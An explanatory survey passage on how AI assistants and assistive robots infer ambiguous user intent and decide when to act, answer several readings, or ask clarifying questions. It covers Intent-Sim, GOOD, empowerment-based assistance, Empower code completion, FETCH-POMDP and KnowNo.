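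One request was to translate "There, on the trunk" from English into French. The model generated a question about what type of trunk the user meant. Of the simulated answers, 60% described part of a car and 40% a large box or suitcase. Intent-Sim measures the uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits if all the answers agree and 1 bit if two readings are equally likely. The entropy here is 0.97 bits, so the ambiguity is close to the maximum for two readings.

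A model's outputs can vary because the request is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. A model asked who won an obscure tournament may give a different name every time, although the question is clear and the user can't help. The simpler method of generating ten translations and seeing how much they differ doesn't separate the two cases. Intent-Sim is meant to separate them by looking at what the user might have meant instead of what the model might reply.

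Ten samples give only a rough belief. A reading with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing among them. This hardly matters for the trunk, but it matters a great deal for the project folder if the missing reading is the one in which the user still needs the drafts.

The test results are modest. Zhang and Choi let each method ask a limited number of clarifying questions and measured how much the answers improved the model's output. When GPT-3 answered factual questions, clarifying the 30% of requests that Intent-Sim rated most uncertain brought 49% of the improvement available from clarifying all of them. Choosing requests at random would bring 30%. But comparing the model's own sampled answers worked as well as Intent-Sim in that test.

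In four of six combinations of model and task, Intent-Sim was the best method for identifying which requests would benefit from a clarifying question. Its scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiments used GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are far weaker than current models, so the scores are poor evidence of how well the method would work today.

### Goals that take shape in conversation

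The cup and the bottle are alternatives, and the user had one of them in mind from the start. With requests in words, the possible goals are often compatible, and the user often settles on them during the conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who first asks for cake ingredients, then settles on a vanilla cake for 12 people, adds "no dairy" after a question from the assistant, and later names particular brands.

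A user can have several of these goals at once, so an assistant needs to assign probabilities to sets of goals. Some of the goals also form only after the interaction begins. Ma and colleagues draw on the view in cognitive science research that people construct preferences as they go rather than simply look them up. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that developers refine their requests step by step.

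A program that assumes a fixed goal is slow to respond when the user changes their mind. In the first cup-and-bottle example, two pushes to the left raised the cup's probability to 0.9. If the user then decided on the bottle and pushed right, the cup would still be more likely after one push, at 0.64. The bottle would become more likely only after a second push, because the program would count the old pushes as evidence about the new goal.

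Ma and colleagues therefore let the possible goals change during the conversation. In their method, GOOD, a language model proposes new sets of goals after each exchange, including some goals the user has only implied, and removes the unlikely sets. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. Each win adds two winning points to a set's record and each loss adds two losing points, with smaller amounts for ties. The set's score is its winning points divided by its total points, so a set with three wins and one loss scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

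Such a score reflects only rank, though it is easy to mistake for a probability. If the model ranks three sets from first to third, they score 1, 0.5 and 0, whether the first is slightly more likely than the others or almost certain. An assistant can use the scores to decide which reading to consider first, but hindsight optimization depends on how much more likely that reading is. Intent-Sim's shares are rough, but they are more useful for that purpose.

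A small test by Ma and colleagues suggests that proposing goals is harder than ranking them. They took 30 multiple-choice questions and reworded each answer option four times, giving 20 candidates per question. Comparing the candidates in pairs picked a correct one every time, while asking the model directly for the most likely one worked about 60% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. These were test questions, not user requests, but the same problem would arise with requests.

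In larger tests on shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat a model that simply read the whole conversation, at a somewhat higher cost per round. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring. In a smaller comparison, people's scores mostly agreed with the automated judge's.

An assistant that lets goals change may drop something the user still wants. "Make it chocolate instead" should replace vanilla but leave "no dairy" in place. GOOD clears its whole list of goals if the conversation becomes too long for the model, so an early restriction could disappear even though the user changed nothing.

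### Users who adapt to the assistant

The grasping study already cast doubt on the assumption that users steer as if the robot weren't helping. Javdani and colleagues describe an alternative by Nikolaidis and colleagues (2017), in which each user has an adaptability, or likelihood of changing goals because of what the robot does. The robot treats adaptability as another hidden quantity and estimates it during the task. In a related model for human-robot teams, the robot also uses its estimate to guide people towards goals with a higher reward.

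For example, suppose the robot knows that the right-hand cup is easier to reach, and nudges a user who is heading for the left one. Adaptable users go along with a nudge 80% of the time, stubborn users do so 20% of the time, and both types are equally common. If the user resists once, the probability that they are adaptable falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If they resist again, it falls to about 0.06, and the robot might as well help with the left cup. However, according to Javdani and colleagues, the model becomes computationally intractable when positions and movements are continuous, as they are for a real arm.

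This way of steering people makes sense when the robot knows which goal is better, for instance because one route is blocked. It is harder to justify for the project folder, where only the user knows whether the drafts still matter. If an assistant proposes deleting them and the user replies "fine", the user may have wanted that already, or may have just gone along with a confident suggestion. An assistant that ignores the second possibility will overestimate how much the reply shows about what the user wants. A robot would make a similar mistake if it took its own movements as evidence of the user's goal.

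Adaptation can also help, as it did in the paperclip game. People who know that an assistant has only their words to go on can add a detail they would leave out with a colleague.

### What one sentence can settle

Most of the differences so far make the text assistant's problem harder, but it has the great advantage of better evidence about what the user wants. In the cup-and-bottle example, a push to the left is three times as likely from someone who wants the cup, so each push triples the odds. Suppose that "Move the old drafts into an archive" is a thousand times as likely from someone who wants an archive as from someone who wants the drafts gone. It would take seven pushes in a row to shift the odds as much as that one request, and more in practice, because successive pushes give mostly the same information.

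Steering can't always show what a user wants, however much of it the robot observes. If two objects both lie straight ahead, pushing forward a hundred times doesn't indicate which one the user wants any better than pushing once. In the tests of Casper, accuracy kept rising until the model had about 100 time steps of the user's steering. In one task, 40 steps weren't enough to determine whether a toy was going into a basket or a bag, which the words "in the basket" would have settled. Words can also rule out options. A shopper who says "no dairy" excludes products that neither the shopper nor the assistant has looked at yet.

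Javdani and colleagues give two reasons for robots not to rely on words. They argue that users can't specify a point on a continuum precisely by voice, and they cite earlier work suggesting that robots which require explicit communication make poor collaborators. The first reason also applies to some text requests, such as asking for a letter with a particular level of formality. The second is weaker for chat, where the user is already typing and the assistant can usually wait for an answer.

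Zhang and Choi measured how much one clarifying question and its answer improve a model's accuracy. In their translation test, they gave GPT-3 sentences with two possible meanings and checked whether it rated the intended translation above the other one. Without clarification, GPT-3 was right 50% of the time, as the design of the test guaranteed. With clarification, it was right 85.8% of the time. On factual questions, where one meaning is often the obvious one, accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 61.8%.

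These are favourable conditions, because a program that knew the possible meanings wrote both the question and the answer. The model also has to be able to use the answer. Two versions of Llama 2 did slightly worse on translation with the clarification than without it, which Zhang and Choi attribute to the models' weak translation ability.

The advantage also depends on the user writing the sentence that settles what they mean. Someone who types "Clean up the project folder" may not notice that the request can be read another way, and so has no reason to add the words that would rule out that reading.

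## Doing useful work while the request is still unclear

If a user types "Clean up the project folder" and then leaves the office, the assistant can still do something useful. A robot arm that doesn't know which of two cups the user wants can move forward when both lie ahead, and an assistant working with text or code has roughly similar options. It can start with the work that every interpretation of the request requires, take a step it can reverse, or stop where the interpretations call for different actions. It can also state an assumption and continue, or answer several interpretations in one reply.

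### Archive or delete, with nobody to ask

Suppose again that there is a 0.7 probability that the user wants the drafts deleted and a 0.3 probability that the user wants them archived. There is no backup, and the assistant can't ask. The values below are invented. Archiving by mistake loses two points, because it only leaves some clutter.

| Action | User wanted deletion (0.7) | User wanted an archive (0.3) | Expected value |
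| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Archive | 8 | 10 | **8.6** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deletion is the worst action here, even though it is the more likely reading of the request. A predict-then-act assistant with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would do nothing, which is safe but scores 8.6 points less than it could.

Deleting is better than doing nothing once the probability of that reading is above 0.8, but it is better than archiving only above about 0.96. An assistant that only chooses between acting on its best guess and doing nothing will therefore delete too early, when archiving is still the better choice.

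A reversible step isn't always the safe one. Suppose the drafts contain customer data that the company must erase by tonight if the user meant deletion. Archiving and doing nothing might each be worth −20 under that reading. The expected values become −11 for archiving and −14 for doing nothing, so deleting, at −5, is now the least bad choice.

Compromising doesn't help either. If the assistant deletes half the drafts and archives the other half, and the value is proportional to the number of files, the result is worth 1.8, midway between −5 and 8.6. A compromise can be even worse in written work. If "a report for the board" could mean a one-page summary or a forty-page analysis, a fifteen-page report may be useless under either reading.

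### Starting with the work that every reading needs

Before it moves or deletes anything, the assistant has to find out which files are drafts and which are final. It needs that list under both readings of the request, so the work isn't wasted. The search may also turn up evidence of what the user wants. If the folder contains a note saying "keep old versions until the audit", the assistant learns something the user forgot to mention.

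*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes a similar approach to longer tasks. An AI asked for a literature review could first produce a rough draft, such as a list of themes, so that the user can remove a theme before the system uses resources on the full review. People can often recognize what they want more easily than they can specify it. This is an untested design proposal.

The work shared by the possible readings of a request eventually runs out, just as the arm can only move forward until the cups lie to either side. The assistant has to notice when this happens. If it has thought of only one reading, it will miss that point because every step will look like shared work.

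### Helping without guessing the goal

One line of research uses a measure called empowerment instead of listing the possible readings of a request. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 to describe how much control an agent has over its surroundings. In simple cases, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the agent can reach. Someone who can reach four rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Access to four more rooms raises this to 3 bits, but a second door into a room they can already enter adds nothing.

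In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that an assistant should increase the person's empowerment instead of inferring their goal. In their illustration, a robot controls several doors and wrongly infers that a person wants door B, when they want C. A robot that maximizes empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

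One experiment compared goal inference with empowerment in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person and the assistant could move the blocks. With the person in the centre and two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference always succeeded, averaging 2.57 steps. It succeeded 55% of the time when the true goal was missing from the list, and 50% when every square was a candidate. Empowerment always succeeded but was slower, averaging 4.8 steps.

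The failures of goal inference resemble the silent-user problem. The assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again.

Du and colleagues also tested a simplified version with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A program shared the controls but didn't receive the flags' location. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the program's training rewarded empowerment, compared with 17% when it didn't. The program had learned to slow and steady the craft, which helps wherever the player wants to land. But when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the program kept the craft hovering and prevented it from landing.

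Landing gives up the options that hovering keeps open. Similarly, an assistant that cared only about keeping options open would never delete a draft from the folder, even when clearly asked to. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) acknowledges this conflict between preserving options and doing what people want, giving the example of a family whose choice of holidays narrows after having a child. An assistant shouldn't try to prevent the family from having the child.

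That work replaces the count of reachable situations with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the person's current action and future states, which measures how strongly the person's actual actions influence what happens later. In tests with simulated human players, the method did better than Du and colleagues' on grids with more blocks and in three kitchens of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. In one cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for the older method.

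There is also a proof that enough long-run effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward, but it assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations. The goals behind real requests aren't spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants their project folder in a random state.

### Stopping before the programmer's next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code completion. Programmers often accept a large block of suggested code and then spend time fixing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop before that part.

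The method takes written programs as training data and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each token, or word fragment, that actually came next. The method multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stays above 2^−η, where the designer chooses η. Further training teaches the assistant to write that stretch and stop.

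Suppose a programmer has typed "for row in" and the next pieces are "grid" with probability 0.95, a colon with 0.99, an indented new line with 0.98, and "if" with 0.5. The running products are 0.95, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.46. With η at 0.32, the cut-off is 0.80, so the completion ends after the new line and the programmer decides what happens inside the loop.

The connection to empowerment comes from a standard identity. Given the code so far,

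I(next token; later code) = H(next token) − H(next token | later code) ≤ H(next token)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Intent-Sim applies to readings. If the next token is easy to predict, H is small, so the programmer has little influence on the program by typing it. The assistant may as well type it for them. Empower estimates the entropy from a single sample, the text that the programmer wrote. The language model that makes the estimate sees only the code and not the problem the program is meant to solve.

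### Simulated programmers

In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The table shows the percentage of 554 competitive-programming problems that each pair solved. "Fixed length" is an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens regardless of what they are, and "best alternative" is the strongest method that Ellis and colleagues compared with Empower.

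| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Fixed length | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

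Empower was ahead in every row, though in the fifth its lead over the best alternative was about the size of the statistical error. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning. In the detailed results, Empower improved on the fixed-length assistant by 31% to 191%, or about 107% on average.

Acceptance rate was a poor measure of usefulness. With Llama 3.3 as the programmer, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had 54–60% of its suggestions accepted, compared with 32–49% for Empower, but Llama solved fewer problems with it. Ellis and colleagues therefore also report a discounted pass rate, on which Empower again led. It multiplies each success by 0.999 raised to the power of 0.1 times the tokens read plus 0.5 times the tokens written, so a correct program that took 1,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing would score 0.82.

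These results are less informative about people for two reasons. The model that played the programmer had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistant learned to predict the same programmer it would later help. The results also don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was best but not how much any of them helped.

### Eighteen real programmers

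In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same small model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

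Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and participants accepted 8.08% of them, compared with 6.18% (a relative increase of 31%). They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion, 9.6 compared with 12.9. Empower was ranked higher on relevance by 61% of participants, but this result was not statistically significant.

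By these figures, people accepted fewer suggestions from Empower in total, roughly 17 against 21, and its suggestions were only about half as long. So people probably benefited from having less to read and reject, rather than from having more code written for them. The reported results don't show whether they solved the problem more often or faster.

The study also can't show that the stopping rule caused the preference, because Empower's extra training or shorter suggestions could explain it too. A better comparison would have been an assistant with the same training and equally short suggestions that stopped at arbitrary points. The simulations included trained assistants that made fixed-length suggestions, but the human study didn't.

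People can also prefer an assistant that doesn't give them more control. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot that made people write their own code, and found that people preferred the agent even though it harmed their understanding of the result.

### Is predictable text text that nobody needs to decide?

Empower depends on the argument that if the assistant can predict what comes next, the user doesn't need to decide it. The argument is plainly right for closing brackets and boilerplate code, but weaker elsewhere.

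The threshold matters a lot. In the main simulations, η was 0.32, so a completion needed a probability of at least 80%. In the human study, η was 4, which lowered the cut-off to 6.25%. At that setting, a training example could include three 50/50 choices before reaching the limit. Ellis and colleagues chose this value because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so the version people liked was much bolder than "complete the obvious and no more" suggests.

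The inequality above guarantees that predictable tokens have little influence, but unpredictable tokens can have little influence too. For example, a variable name can be hard to guess but make no difference to the program. If the assistant stops there, the programmer has to type a few extra characters.

A more serious problem is that the assistant predicts what people usually write, and a particular user may be unusual. If 95% of programmers sort a list in ascending order, the assistant will fill that in, and the other 5% have to notice that it is wrong for them. Agents that choose on people's behalf also tend to make typical choices. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) compared over 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts by 348 people with those of language-model agents, and found the agents' choices less distinctive and less diverse.

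Finally, probability doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the assistant is 85% sure that the user wants the drafts deleted. An 80% cut-off would allow it to delete them, but by the values in the folder example, deleting is worth 2.5 and archiving 8.3. This omission hardly matters in code completion, but it does for an agent that acts without approval. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents that take predictable actions automatically, but they tested it only on competitive programming.

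### Assuming and carrying on

Assistants usually respond to an ambiguous request by choosing one interpretation and answering it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that 80–95% of responses in its tests gave an answer without asking a clarifying question or refusing, although the models often recognized ambiguity when asked to judge it.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants assume the wrong meaning. A simulated user with one meaning in mind corrected the assistant whenever it assumed another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made between 0.8 and 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation, depending on the task. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on general-knowledge questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

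The test makes assuming a meaning look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because it gives every meaning of a question equal weight. Dutta and colleagues paired each of 1,142 general-knowledge questions with its possible meanings, which produced 3,649 pairs. An assistant that always chose the same meaning for a given question would therefore be right in only 31% of cases. Real users presumably intend the most obvious meaning more often than that.

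The test also ends once the user corrects the answer, but by then an agent may have built a lot on its assumption. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because mistakes they hadn't noticed became the basis for later work. They recovered part of the loss when they were told once that something was wrong. These were coding errors, not misread requests, but an unnoticed misreading would presumably spread the same way.

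Stating the assumption should help because it gives the user something to correct, though they may not correct it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who has an agent buy aquarium tickets for a class. The teacher checks the price against the website and approves it, but the agent has assumed that all the children live in the state, and the class has to pay a surcharge on arrival. The teacher could see what the agent had done, but not that residency affected the price.

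Their experiment suggests this is common. Forty-eight people with some statistical training reviewed AI-generated answers to questions such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. In one condition they saw a single analysis, with the choices behind it and the reasons for them. In the other they saw three or nine analyses that made different defensible choices and reached different results.

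When people saw a single analysis, they rarely thought of alternative choices themselves, even though the screen listed the choices the agent had made. When they saw several, they gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The single analysis was always the most extreme one available, so showing alternatives would probably help less in other cases.

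In the folder example, this is a reason for the assistant to mention the other reading as well as the one it chose. It could write, "I moved 34 drafts to an archive instead of deleting them, in case you still need them." If the message stopped at "archive", the user would learn what happened but not that there was a choice.

### Several answers in one reply

If a request has only a few readings and the answers are short, the assistant can answer every reading. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to reply with a list that pairs each answer with its reading. One request was to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" from a database. The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Each reading needs a different database query, so the model can't blend them into one answer, but it can list both queries and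 label each with its reading.

On ambiguous database requests, the trained model covered every valid reading 74% of the time, compared with 4% for the same model given only instructions. On questions about a passage of text, the trained model did so 61% of the time. Human judges found that about nine in ten of the stated readings matched the model's corresponding answers.

The model often added readings that weren't there, even when a question about a passage had only one meaning, so just 41% of the answers in its replies to such questions matched the correct one. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, offering too many readings is better than silently committing to a wrong one. For everyday questions, though, the user has to sort through unneeded alternatives.

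In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to choose between guessing, answering several interpretations of the request, and asking a question. Its reward was the accuracy of the final answer minus a penalty for each question and each word. If answering several interpretations adds m words and raises accuracy by δ, it is worthwhile only when the penalty per word is below δ/m.

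On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, always answering several readings was only slightly more accurate than always answering directly, scoring 15.7 out of 100 compared with 14.3. If the longer answer added 30 words, the gain would justify the length only if the penalty per word were below 0.045 points, which is less than half the lowest penalty tested. On clear questions about financial documents, always giving several answers lowered the score from 71.5 to 63.3.

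Those scores come from a small model that often didn't know the answers, and listing more readings can't fix that. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" There is more than one film, and a model may know the cast of only one, in which case it can cover only that reading. A stronger model should gain more from answering several readings, though it would also be better at guessing the most likely one.

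The burden of extra words also depends on the situation. Berant and colleagues point out that a list of alternatives is cumbersome on a small screen or when spoken aloud. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that people tended to scan long answers for the relevant part but said they valued the completeness. Only one of ten participants directly answered the clarifying questions that came with those answers.

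An agent can go further and prepare several finished versions in parallel, then let the user choose. In the experiment with data analyses, people who saw several analyses spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing them than people who saw one, and reported a higher mental load. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a small sample is a promising middle ground. For the folder, two versions are enough. The agent can prepare one script that archives the drafts and another that deletes them, and run neither until the user returns.

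## How robots decide when to ask

Preparing two scripts only postpones the choice between them, and the assistant eventually needs better evidence of what the user wants. Hindsight optimization doesn't seek this evidence, because it assumes that the goal is about to become clear anyway. Roboticists have built other systems that do seek it. Some make the user's ordinary steering reveal more about the goal, and others ask the user aloud.

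### Making the next push more informative

Some people with severe motor impairments steer a robot arm with a head array, a set of switches in a headrest. The switches move the arm along one dimension at a time, so the user has to keep changing between control modes such as left–right and forward–back. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) has the robot choose the mode in which the user's next movement will best indicate their goal. If a cup stands ahead to the left and a bottle ahead to the right, the robot chooses left–right mode, because moving left or right suggests which object the user wants, while moving forward is consistent with both.

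To compare modes, the program simulates a movement in each direction and predicts how probable each goal would then be. It multiplies the largest probability by the gap between the top two and by the sum of the gaps between all pairs. In the earlier cup-and-bottle example, a left push gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.19. A right push scores 0.37, and a forward push scores 0 because it leaves both goals at 0.5. The full measure also includes how fast the probabilities would diverge if the movement continued, and adds up the scores for all directions in a mode. It is a heuristic, but leaving out any part made it work less well during development.

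Eight people tried the system on reaching and pouring tasks. They could switch modes themselves or press a button to have the robot choose. With the head array, the button significantly reduced the total number of presses. With a joystick, people switched modes less often, but they also had to press the new button, so the total number of presses stayed about the same. Tasks took about as long whether or not the button was available. People completed 92.5% of trials with it and 97.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

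Participants overwhelmingly preferred having the button, though only half called the system user-friendly. The system took 2 to 2.5 seconds to pick a mode and didn't explain its choice. People often requested a mode and then switched out of it without moving, so the robot learned nothing. Gopinath and Argall had told them what the button was for, but it's easy to miss a question when the robot asks it by changing the control mode.

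In a later version, described in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022), the robot also moves itself, taking turns with the person. If it is too uncertain about the person's goal, it moves to the position and control mode where their next input should reveal most about that goal, with a penalty for straying far from the likely goals. Otherwise, it moves towards the most likely goal. In a study with nine people, this reduced mode switches, completion times and the number of turns people needed.

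Gathering information can conflict with making progress. If two bottles stand one behind the other, a person steering the robot forward could want either one. The robot could move to one side, where the bottles lie in different directions, but that is a detour either way. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, built a system that balances the two aims and tested it with people who were doing something else at the same time. Both their system and ordinary shared autonomy, which only pursued the most likely goal, identified goals and finished tasks faster than unassisted steering. There were trade-offs between the two, and neither was clearly better.

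### "This one?"

In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017) built a POMDP called FETCH-POMDP for a robot facing a table with two bowls, two markers and two spoons. The user requests an item by speaking and pointing. The robot can hand something over, wait, or point at an item and ask "this one?" It earns 10 points for handing over the right item and loses 12.5 for the wrong one, 6 for asking a question and 1 for waiting.

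These numbers determine when the robot asks. Suppose only two items are possible and the answer is always reliable. Asking first is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points. Handing over the likelier item without asking is worth 22.5p − 12.5 points on average, where p is the probability that it is the right one. So the robot should ask if p is below about 0.73.

Sixteen people each made 54 requests, divided equally between FETCH-POMDP, a robot that never asked, and one that always asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95% sure. For half the people, the items stood far apart, so pointing was clear. In that setup, all three robots were more than 97% accurate, and FETCH-POMDP was 3.28 seconds faster than the robot that always asked. For the others, identical items stood close together. FETCH-POMDP was then 11.1% more accurate than the robot that never asked and about a second faster than the one that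 always asked.

Constant questions didn't give the best accuracy when the items were close together, though Whitney and colleagues had expected them to. Every answer gave the speech recognizer another chance to make a mistake, such as hearing "yes" as "hand". But the robot that never asked could only wait when it was unsure, and people didn't realize that it needed to hear more.

Pointing at one object at a time and asking "this one?" is a slow way to search, because each "no" rules out only one object. With eight equally likely objects, finding the right one takes 4.4 questions on average, compared with three if each question halves the possibilities. Yang, Lou and Choi (2022), in *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation*, therefore let their robot ask about colour or location before it points, with questions such as "what is the color of the target, red or green?"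 Their system, Attr-POMDP, gives such a question a third of the penalty it gives pointing.

They tested it on photographs and on a real robot, using deliberately vague requests that sometimes named only a type of object or no object at all.

| Method | Accuracy on photographs | Questions | Accuracy on real robot | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 27.34% | 0 | 45.71% | 0 |
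| Random questions | 80.28% | 3.46 | 78.57% | 3.74 |
| FETCH-POMDP | 87.24% | 2.61 | 81.43% | 3.20 |
| Attr-POMDP | 92.69% | 1.71 | 91.43% | 2.03 |

Asking any questions produced most of the improvement. Careful planning added another 12 or 13 points and roughly halved the number of questions.

The robot also asked 1.42 questions on average when the request was clear. Its vision model picked the right object for only 85.54% of clear requests, and the questions raised this to 98.85%. Users therefore had to answer questions about an object they had already described properly. A better vision model would make many of those questions unnecessary, but the robot would still need to ask about vague requests.

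### KnowNo: choosing a success rate instead of a price

To use a POMDP, a designer has to set penalties for questions and mistakes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model, in which the designer instead chooses a success rate, such as 85%. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

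1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The program asks the model which option is right and records the probability it gives to each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias against actions that take more words to describe.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

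The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. It needs calibration data, which here means example tasks whose right action is known. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the right actions these probabilities:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10

For a success rate of 80%, the rule is to multiply the number of examples plus one by 0.8 and round up. With nine examples, this gives 8, so the cutoff is the eighth-highest score, 0.35. If a new task comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked together. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight and so reaching the cutoff.

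If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.10, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest score the right actions receive at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. They used 400 calibration examples and a slightly stricter cutoff, which makes the guarantee hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

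The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. A poor model gives correct actions low scores, which lowers the cutoff and leaves more options to ask about. In a kitchen test, plans were correct 87% of the time with either language model, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

Even with the better model, the robot often asked for help. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the target was for 75% of plans to be right. With help, 76% were right, compared with 41% without it. The robot asked at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. With a simpler way of setting the cutoff, it needed help at 72% of the steps and in every trial to reach the same success rate.

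### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over tasks. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are clear and the robot gets all of them right. It can then misread 15 of the 20 ambiguous ones and still meet a target of 85%.

It also counts all mistakes equally, whether the robot puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl or a metal bowl in the microwave. In the folder example, deletion had a probability of 0.7 and archiving 0.3. If the model's scores matched those probabilities, a cutoff of 0.35 would leave only deletion, and the assistant would delete the drafts without asking. With a cutoff of 0.25, it would ask. The cutoff depends on how the model scored other people's requests, not on whether anyone can recover the drafts. The designer could demand a 99% success rate, but then the assistant would also ask more often about harmless choices.

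The calibration examples have to resemble the tasks the robot will meet. This is manageable for one robot in one kitchen. Labelling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting these examples in the user's home, with the user stating what they meant. But a general-purpose assistant gets requests of every kind, and nobody can be sure that future requests will resemble the calibration examples.

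The guarantee also assumes that people answer truthfully, that the model receives a complete text description of the objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. Option E partly solves the problem that a generated list of readings may omit the right one. If E is among the options that remain, the person can supply the missing action.

### Fewer unnecessary questions

Later researchers have tried to make such robots ask less, or at least ask better questions. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) point out in *Introspective Planning* that asking less isn't good in itself, because a robot should ask whenever the request is ambiguous. They measure an overask rate, which is how often the robot is unsure although the task is clear, and an overstep rate, which is how often it is wrong when it is sure. A question can also include options that don't fit the request, as when a robot told to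 bring a soda offers a choice of Coke, Sprite and an apple.

Their planner looks up explanations of similar past tasks and reasons about the new one before it scores the options. Combined with conformal prediction, it kept the statistical guarantee while asking fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction.

Unlike the two approaches above, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) assigns penalties to mistakes, using a simulated arm that has just failed, for instance by dropping an object. A wrong repair carries ten times the penalty of a retry, a question carries three times the penalty of a retry, and the person's answer is right 80% of the time. With these values, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If a question carried the same penalty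 as a wrong repair, the robot should never ask.

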